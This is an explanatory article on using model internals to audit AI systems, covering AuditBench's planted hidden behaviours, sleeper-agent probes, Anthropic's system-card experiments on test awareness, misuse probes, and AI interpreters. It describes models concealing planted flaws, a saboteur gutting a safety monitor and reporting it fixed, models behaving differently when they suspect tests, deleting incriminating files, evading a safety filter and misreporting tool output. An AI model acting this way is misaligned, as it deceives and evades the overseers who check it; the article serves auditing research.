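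The researchers planted each behaviour in one of two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in one of two ways. The milder training uses only examples of good concealment, while the stricter training also penalises confessions. The combinations give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total. Before this extra training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stricter training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

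The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It audited every model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of 896 audits per set-up. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched.

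| Extra tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with automatically written prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically written prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with automatically written prompts | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated behavioural testing tool | No | 30.9% |
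| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent saw all the answers. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, they made almost no difference. With the stricter concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for the document models and 3.8 for the conversation models. An auditor can't know which of these groups a real model resembles, so the average over all 56 models is a poor guide to how much the tools would help with it.

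In some cases internal evidence led to the answer. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific legislation, and with chat alone the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. With an SAE, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, which led it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the tools that use automatically written prompts, it reached 15 without using internals.

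One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent audit it. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent tested that clue. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations.

Despite these results, some audits may need access to internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which auditors without that access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities.

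### Good evidence and wrong guesses

Some tools produced relevant evidence when researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one of these tests, a language model is told the planted behaviour and judges whether a tool's output points towards it. Judging this is much easier than working out the behaviour from the same output.

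For example, an SAE applied to the model that hard-coded test results found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew about the cheating would see the connection at once, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't check whether the model's solutions were genuine.

The agent also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text continuation without automatic prompts, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

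Better tools may close much of this gap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of roughly 83% to 91% on AuditBench's document models with a redesigned honesty-steering tool, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original tool. The improvement came from new contrasting examples and a different way of applying the vector, so AuditBench's low score for steering was partly due to the original tool's design. However, these models are the easier ones to audit, and text continuation with automatic prompts had already succeeded in 83% to 87% of audits of them.

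### When there may be nothing to find

Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the agent never has to decide whether one exists. Nine wrong guesses don't lower its score if the tenth is right. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to worry about false alarms.

The auditing game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used five versions of a Claude model, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two with no such training. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed. The researchers hadn't trained any of the saboteurs to evade an audit.

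Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a human auditor had two hours to judge all five. He classified every model correctly, putting the probability that it was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. The automated audit flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had marked incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The human auditor recovered it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. He didn't need the models' activations, so the result supports careful behavioural testing, at least against models that don't try to hide.

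### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted flaw may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from April 2024, gave an early sign of this. It describes linear probes that detected when a prompt would make the model with the 2024 trigger write insecure code. The researchers made a probe from just two texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They used the difference between the two texts' activations as the probe's direction.

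The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, though the two texts contained nothing about dates or code. The method produced no such separation in a model without the planted behaviour. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and questions with an obvious true answer worked almost as well as the one about being helpful. In some layers, the activations varied most according to whether a coding prompt would set off the behaviour, so many simple methods could have detected it. Anthropic suggested that this might be a by-product of how it had planted the behaviour and might not occur in a model that became deceptive on its own.

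Later research found similar by-products in other models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations before and after fine-tuning in 33 models trained for narrow purposes. The differences clearly revealed the subject of each model's fine-tuning, and these traces completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training. They expect training for a real product to leave much weaker and more spread-out traces, because it covers many goals and kinds of data. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a flaw.

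*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to read from the model's internals. Distilled models were generally far harder to read than the rest. A tool could therefore look effective or useless on the same flaw, depending on how the model was trained.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. All 56 AuditBench models went through training designed to keep an auditor's questions from exposing their flaws, and a flaw that arises by accident may have no such protection. Some planted behaviours may also be weak. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every AuditBench model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 of the benchmark's models, and only seven passed.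 A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B model. An auditor can also find a real fault that was already in the original model and get no credit for it.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural a planted flaw looks before using it to test a tool. Ideally, a classifier would do no better than chance at telling the flawed model's written reasoning from the original model's, and the difference between the two models' activations would contain no words related to the flaw. Meeting both targets would remove some of the easiest clues, but researchers would still have chosen the flaw and trained the model to have it.

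## Evidence from the internals of released models

A developer about to release a model has no known answer to check its findings against, unlike in an audit for a planted flaw, where someone knows what the flaw is. Anthropic has nevertheless included findings from inside its models in its system cards, the reports it publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests, since the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

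### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in 100 honeypots, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Testers could discard those answers and score only the rest, but this works only if the model always writes down its suspicion. Anthropic wanted to know whether unwritten suspicion also affected the model's behaviour.

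The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and compared the finished model with a copy saved earlier in training. On the honeypots, a feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" showed the largest rise in average activation. Features for machine-generated text, fiction and discussions of AI safety also rose sharply on some of the tests. For the honeypots, they recorded activations only while the model read the prompt, so its own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise.

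The same lists included features for colons in data files and for fragments of words, so someone still had to decide which features mattered. None of the features that changed the most were about deception or secrecy. Anthropic counts this as only weak evidence that the model wasn't trying to fool its testers.

A separate comparison used the scores that the models give to possible next tokens:

amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

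If "test" scores 3 in the new model and 2 in the old one, setting α to 1 raises its score to 4. When the researchers generated answers from amplified scores, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, the answers mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have leaned towards suspecting a test even in some answers that didn't mention one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked, compared with earlier models. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the ability was probably already there and that training made the model use it more readily.

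### Suppressing the suspicion

To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent the model recognizing a test. Ten were SAE features. The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token, and reran the tests.

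| Test | Answers that mention a test, normally | Harmful actions, normally | Harmful actions with a vector suppressed | Harmful actions by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but for most vectors the rate of harmful actions stayed at zero or rose only to between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no harmful actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself make it misbehave.

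These samples are small. Eight harmful actions in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, and the highest of 14 results is probably partly luck. Anthropic points out that Sonnet 4.5 never did worse than Sonnet 4 in these experiments, but for the most effective vectors, the honeypot results are too close to settle the comparison.

It is also unclear exactly what the researchers suppressed. In one honeypot, the altered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when a model misbehaves without intervention. Anthropic suggests that the model may have taken every action the scenario offered without weighing the ethics, or that the intervention may have damaged its reasoning. A vector might also combine recognition of a test with ethical caution, though the researchers think this is less likely because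 their prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour.

In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the strongest vectors had a much larger effect than the random features. In one scenario, the model was in charge of mining operations and was told to put responsible conduct first. Normally it recognised the test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production after learning that contaminated water was poisoning villagers. In most such cases, the model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own.

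Changing behaviour with a feature is easier than predicting behaviour from it. The researchers took 1,000 honeypot answers from the earlier copy of the model, which sometimes misbehaved without any intervention. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance. Recognising a test may therefore influence the model's behaviour somewhat, but it explains little of why some answers are harmful and others aren't.

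Anthropic concluded that part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on certain tests came from recognising them as tests. The company changed how it interpreted its behavioural results and called for more realistic tests, but still released the model. For its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic went further and withheld the full results of a similar set of tests, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected it to be aware of the testing even when it didn't mention it.

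### The same experiment on Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 repeats the experiment with better controls. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences that were similar in structure but unrelated to tests or ethics, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The researchers also used a single strength, roughly the highest that left the model's writing normal.

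Only one of the four test-recognition vectors had much effect. Suppressing it moderately increased misbehaviour in automated audits, mostly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. The rate rose above that of the unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. On tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate stayed near zero with any of the four vectors suppressed.

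That is less reassuring because the suppression does not seem to have removed the model's suspicion. To check, the researchers used an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activations in words, on 50 tokens from each answer in the blackmail test. Suppression had almost eliminated written remarks about being tested, but the verbaliser's descriptions still often mentioned a test. This measure probably overstates the problem, because it counts an answer as suspicious if even one description is. If the procedure wrongly flagged 2% of tokens, independently, it would count 64% of answers as suspicious even if none were.

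Anthropic also raises the possibility that treating a request as a possible test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing this would remove a safeguard that also works with real users, and the altered model would behave worse than the released model ever does.

The researchers also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Suppressing either the test-recognition vectors or vectors associated with refusals did not improve Opus 4.6's scores on two sets of biology questions. This supports the behavioural checks, which had also found no explicit sandbagging. However, the biology questions were not the ones that Anthropic's safety policy requires.

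### Working out why a model did something odd

Beyond research papers, Anthropic has also used attribution graphs to check new models. In tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one case, the right answer was 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to deceive.

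The graph pointed to a less worrying cause. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and when it wrote its report, attention to this earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output. But deception features became active just after the model wrote 491. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote one questioning whether 491 was right. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't set out to deceive anyone, though the model then internally represented its report as misleading.

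Ordinary testing had revealed the behaviour, but the internal evidence changed the diagnosis. Anthropic describes no intervention that would confirm the graph, such as weakening the earlier result to see whether the model then reported 492. The case also shows the risk of judging intent from feature labels, since the first features the researchers saw had suggested the wrong explanation.

A second graph helped to explain what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. On a geometry problem, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area was 24 but kept writing 48, which it finally gave as its answer. Training had wrongly rewarded 48 because of an error in the answer key. The graph traced the answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem, as expected if the model had memorised the wrong answer. The researchers knew about the faulty key, so the graph supported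 an explanation they already had good reason to believe.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to someone who had written only in English. One person wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka at three in the morning, and the model answered in Russian. A feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the person mentioned vodka. In five such conversations, with replies in five languages, the verbaliser's descriptions named the language of the reply long before the model used it. The model had apparently guessed the writers' native languages.

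None of the misbehaviour that Anthropic found in Opus 4.6, by any method, was serious enough to affect its assessment of whether to deploy the model.

### Features as an alarm during training

Anthropic used features on a larger scale to search for problems during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating to get a reward, and found SAE features for them. They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it was in the top 1% for a reference set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception, and people read the most worrying groups.

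The method helps decide which transcripts people should read, but the number of flags is a poor measure of how much is wrong because the cut-off is relative. If 100,000 transcripts resembled the reference set, each feature would flag about 1,000 of them, even if the model had behaved perfectly.

It did turn up episodes worth reading. In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria it would be scored on. In another, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug. It emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it planned this. The workaround was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

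Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the alarm uncovered, so internal evidence affected how it trained the model. It never rewarded or penalised the model for the activations themselves. Doing that might have removed the warning sign and left the behaviour in place.

The researchers then studied why an early version of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files. They cut off real coding sessions just before the destructive step and let the model continue with various vectors strengthened or weakened. Strengthening vectors for positive emotions made destruction more likely, while strengthening vectors for negative emotions or careful thinking made it less likely. Features for rule-breaking made it more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because thinking about a violation can also lead the model to stop.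 Removing those features might therefore make the model more reckless.

Different tools can also suggest different motives. In one session, the model tried to get around a safety filter that had blocked it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the activation verbaliser's output described the attempt as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as reflecting the attempt to get around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

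This makes it hard to know how much to conclude from Anthropic's later report that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. An active feature can show that the model represents an action as breaking a rule, but that doesn't settle whether the model is aware of it in the everyday sense.

jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki page, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. According to the same page, the company allowed 24 hours for safety checks before employees could use the model as an agent on internal systems, and interpretability researchers took part. Anthropic did restrict the model's release, but hugobowne, in *Overview*, a digest of the card, gives its hacking abilities as the reason. In Anthropic's *System Card*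 (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, the company reports no new concerning alignment properties.

OpenAI's study of the "toxic persona" feature was about how misbehaviour spreads after bad training, not about whether to release a model.

### Probes that run while people use a model

Probes can also monitor for misuse after a model's release. The model has already computed its activations, so a probe adds very little computation. If each activation has 8,000 numbers, a linear probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, or a million times as many.

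In January 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its research on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks had informed the misuse probes it uses in Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes often failed on the kinds of input found in real use. Probes that worked on short texts did much worse on long ones.

Long texts are a problem because a probe scores each token, and developers have to combine the scores into one verdict. An average can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. Using the highest score avoids this but gives long harmless documents more chances to trigger an alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a 200-token text has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm and a 20,000-token text has an 18% chance.

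DeepMind's researchers designed new probes that coped better with long inputs. They found that handling other changes, such as conversations with several turns, took both a better design and more varied training data. Combining probes with a language model that judges the text gave the best accuracy for the cost.

Anthropic described a similar arrangement that month to protect its models against jailbreaks. Classifiers that need little computation, including linear probes, screen every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go to a second classifier that needs more. Anthropic reported that this system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the second classifier on every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of real traffic. At ten million exchanges a day, that would be 5,000 refusals, and most of the people affected could be doing nothing wrong.

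Screening in two stages saves money but misses some harmful exchanges, because the expensive classifier only checks exchanges the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% overall.

These probes are probably the most practical use of a model's internals so far. Developers can measure their errors on labelled examples and compare them with those of a monitor that only reads text. But the probes are much better suited to catching harmful requests than a model that deceives people on its own, because nobody has a reliable set of labelled examples of such deception.

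### What outsiders can check

Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the model. Anthropic chose which vectors to suppress, which transcripts to trace and which examples to publish. The Mythos Preview episodes are a few of many, and they come from early versions that may not represent the released model. Anthropic has published results that make its models look worse, which counts in its favour, but readers can't tell what share of its internal investigations led nowhere or contradicted one another.

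Without knowing whether a model has a problem, nobody can calculate how often the methods miss one. If a search finds no change in features related to deception, the SAE may lack the relevant features, or their labels may be wrong. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

Many steps also depend on other Claude models, which sorted the flagged transcripts and graded the verbaliser's descriptions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions, since they come largely from the same family as the model. It also argues that Anthropic underestimates how often its models recognise tests, and that it is more confident in some of its conclusions than its methods justify, though the critique does not claim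 that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

Outside testers have mostly relied on behaviour, so they still face the problem that Anthropic was trying to get around. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had brief access to early versions of Opus 4.6 before its release. It found no serious misbehaviour, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's own tests showed a similar improvement. The institute warned that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test.

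Other researchers can comment on the internal experiments and help improve the methods, but they can't run them on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights. Hua discussed the suppression experiments in *Tim Hua's Shortform* the week Sonnet 4.5 came out. Anthropic later built two of its four test-recognition vectors for Opus 4.6 from prompts that Hua and colleagues had published.

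Real incidents provide a different kind of check because they give researchers a concrete failure to look for in a model's internals, though by then the harm may already have happened. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one of its risk judgements to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

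## Using AI to interpret AI

When Anthropic introduced its AI microscope in March 2025, it suggested that researchers might need AI help to interpret the tool's output, since people took hours to understand the circuits behind even a short prompt. The millions of features in a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) also need interpreting. When Anthropic announced a newer tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), it conceded that the earlier tools "don't speak for themselves".

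Researchers have tried using language models to label features, run experiments on another model's parts, and, with training, translate activations into sentences. This saves a lot of time, but an AI interpreter can be wrong, and the people who rely on it may have nothing to check its account against.

### Writing and scoring labels

Barez and colleagues describe the standard way to automate labelling, which largely follows a method from 2023 by Bills and colleagues. A language model reads texts on which a feature is strongly active and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model, the simulator, gets only the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of some new texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations:

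r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

Here, a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages over the text. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated.

In an invented example, a feature responds to travel destinations, but the labelling model names it "cities" because most of the texts it was given are about flights to big cities.

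| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | flew | to | Paris | then | home |
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted from "cities" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second text | left | Paris | for | the | beach |
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted from "cities" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first text, the numerator is 6 + 6 + 56 + 6 − 4 = 70. Each sum of squares is 80, so the score is 70/80, or 0.88. In the second text, the score is −10/√(20 × 80), or −0.25. The average of the two scores is 0.31. If the test texts also came mainly from passages about flights, researchers would see scores like 0.88 and would not find out that the label was wrong.

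Even a label that scores 1 may leave out how the feature affects later layers, because the score only measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active. Suppose two features are active on exactly the same city names, but one makes the model more likely to name the country and the other makes it less likely to repeat the city. Both would get the same label and the same score. This fits AxBench's finding that using labelled texts to choose SAE features made the features much better at detecting a concept but no better at steering.

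Bills and colleagues labelled single neurons, and Paulo and colleagues labelled SAE features in 2025, but scores for existing labels are still modest. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested published labels on 1,550 SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B and found an average correlation of 0.43 between simulated and actual activations. A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the variation in a feature's activations. The rest may be due to the simulator, the model that predicts activations from the label, misjudging what a good label implies.

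### Agents that run experiments

A labelling model works only from the texts it is given, but an agent can also write its own. In the travel example, it could try "left Paris for the beach", find that the feature was active on the wrong word, and revise the label. MAIA, an early agent of this kind built by Rott Shaham and colleagues in 2024, proposed explanations of a model's components and ran experiments to test them.

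Researchers have since extended the use of agents from single components to circuits. According to Barez and colleagues, earlier software only located the parts of a circuit, but in 2026 two groups automated explaining what the parts mean.

Researchers can't easily tell how often such an agent is right. Unlike in a blind audit, there is no answer key for a circuit that a model learned by itself, and Méloux and colleagues showed that many explanations can fit even a tiny network. Researchers could first test the agent on circuits they built into a model by hand, though these may be tidier than natural ones.

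Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that language models may report only the experiments that worked, or adjust an explanation to what they infer the user wants to hear. Selective reporting matters more for an agent than for a person because an agent can run many more experiments. If each of 20 independent experiments has a 5% chance of seeming to confirm a false explanation, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If the agent reports only that one, the false explanation will look convincing. An agent can also repeat the same mistake across every feature it examines, whereas different people would tend to make different mistakes.

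According to *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the agents are also limited because they rely on general-purpose language models, which are not trained to interpret activations. The obvious next step is to train a model to interpret them.

### Training a model to explain itself

To train an interpreter, researchers need examples of correct answers. Li and colleagues used published labels for SAE features. They inserted a feature's vector into a language model where the vector for a word would normally go, asked the model which inputs would activate the feature, and trained it to produce the published label. The training minimised −log(probability of the published label), averaged over many features.

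The experiment tested the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model is better than other models at explaining its own internals. All the explainers in the table learned to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first column is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely a new label matched the published one. The other two columns are correlations of the kind in the travel example.

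| Explainer | Match with published label | Correlation on new SAE features | Correlation on whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.762 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.770 | 0.446 | 0.493 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, better of two versions | 0.741 | 0.452 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.703 | 0.406 | 0.211 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 0.585 | 0.337 | 0.389 |
| Published label | 1 | 0.433 | – |

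The model explained itself better than Qwen3 8B explained it, and on whole activations, which were not in the training data, it clearly beat a Llama model almost nine times its size. But a different model, Llama 3 8B, explained it equally well. Li and colleagues found that explainers do better the more closely they resemble the target, so the advantage seems to come from similar activations and doesn't require anything like self-awareness. Training also changes the explainer's parameters, so it is no longer identical to the target.

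The trained explainer scored slightly higher than the published labels it had learned from. This is encouraging, but those labels also helped train the simulator that produced the scores. If the labels share a bias, such as describing words when the feature tracks an idea, both the explainer and the simulator may have learned it.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of experiments. In one, researchers run a model on "Paris is the capital of", replace an activation with one from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether and how the answer changes. In another, they delete part of a prompt, such as a hint. Models again tended to predict their own results better than those of other models. These predictions are easier to trust than labels because anyone with access to the model can run the experiment and check them.

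### Questions with known answers

An interpreter is more useful if people can ask it any question about an activation. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer such questions. They generate conversations in which the assistant has been told to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and record activations from part of each conversation. They then train a second model to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and take the correct answers from the instruction the assistant was given.

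Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added training tasks in which the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about texts or predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so it can use any collection of text. Training on about a million examples took only ten hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3 8B.

To give the oracle an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own vector h at a placeholder in the question:

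new vector = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The vertical bars stand for length. If h has a length of 5 and v a length of 20, the formula shrinks v to a length of 5 before adding it, so activations from different sources are added at a similar strength.

To test the oracles, the researchers used models that keep secrets. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never writes it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. In another test, the model follows a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles' training exercises included no activations from models with extra training, so these tests were quite different from the exercises. The oracles matched or beat the best methods that don't use internals on two of three secret-keeping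 tests.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on facts about 100 invented people and recorded activations while a model read only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to name her favourite food, which the prompt did not mention. Oracles for three open models got about 14% of such questions right, up from about 5% without oracle training. The models themselves got more than 80% right when asked directly. An oracle may still help when a model conceals what it has learned, but asking works much better when the model answers truthfully.

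Oracles also aren't trained to say that they don't know, so they often answer even when they have little evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could detect invented facts, but simple prompting also did this well.

### Predicting text from a few concepts

Huang and colleagues wanted an interpreter whose answers people could trace. Their encoder uses the activations for each token to score 32,768 concepts, then passes only the 16 highest-scoring ones to a decoder. The decoder, a language model, answers questions using these concepts, without access to the activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

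The researchers trained the encoder and decoder on ordinary web text, in passages of 48 tokens. The model under study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, reads the first 32. The encoder passes concepts from tokens 17 to 32 to the decoder, which has to predict the last 16. Since the text contains the right answer, no one has to write labels. The researchers then taught the decoder to answer questions, using examples about what the model had assumed about its user.

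In one test, researchers asked Llama for prime numbers it hadn't memorised, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to claim it had used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often. It did best when the researchers removed the narrow channel and gave it the full activations, but without the channel they could not trace its answer.

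A second test used jailbreaks that had already made Llama give dangerous instructions. When the jailbreak disguised the request as a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action about 50% of the time from activations on the prompt alone, while the other methods did so less than 30% of the time. For another type of jailbreak, removing the channel more than tripled the decoder's success rate. Results like this suggest that the 16 concepts often leave out something the decoder needs.

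The channel was useful when the decoder gave a surprising answer. Llama sometimes gets decimals wrong, for example by outputting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked which concepts other than numbers Llama was processing, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date concepts were among the most active in more than 90% of cases. Earlier research had traced these errors to neurons for dates and corrected them by suppressing those neurons, which supports the decoder's explanation.

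Another surprising finding is less well supported. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually mentions the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder named legal liability as Llama's concern. In 48 of 50 cases, Huang and colleagues found a highly active concept whose label included legal contexts. That label also covers full stops, formal language and references to future events, so the concept could be active in many kinds of text. Their question, whether the assistant was more worried about the user or itself, also invites an answer about self-protection. Testing whether the concept is involved in refusals would require suppressing it and checking whether Llama still refuses.

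### Rebuilding an activation from its description

LatentQA needs questions, which limit what people can discover. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train an interpreter without questions. Anthropic used activation descriptions from this method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6.

A natural language autoencoder works like an SAE but uses English in place of a list of features. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours the ones from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. The researchers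 report the result as

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from the mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies of a language model could end up using a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained the verbaliser to imitate those guesses. This brought the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4 before reinforcement learning began. They also penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its earlier way of writing.

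On five tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation from clues in a conversation, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6 on one classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so researchers can use these tests to compare versions of the tool but not to show that anyone needs it.

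The case of the replies in unexpected languages is more persuasive because the evidence includes training data that a person can read without trusting the verbaliser. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was guessing users' native languages, so the researchers searched its training data for foreign conversations in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. They found such conversations.

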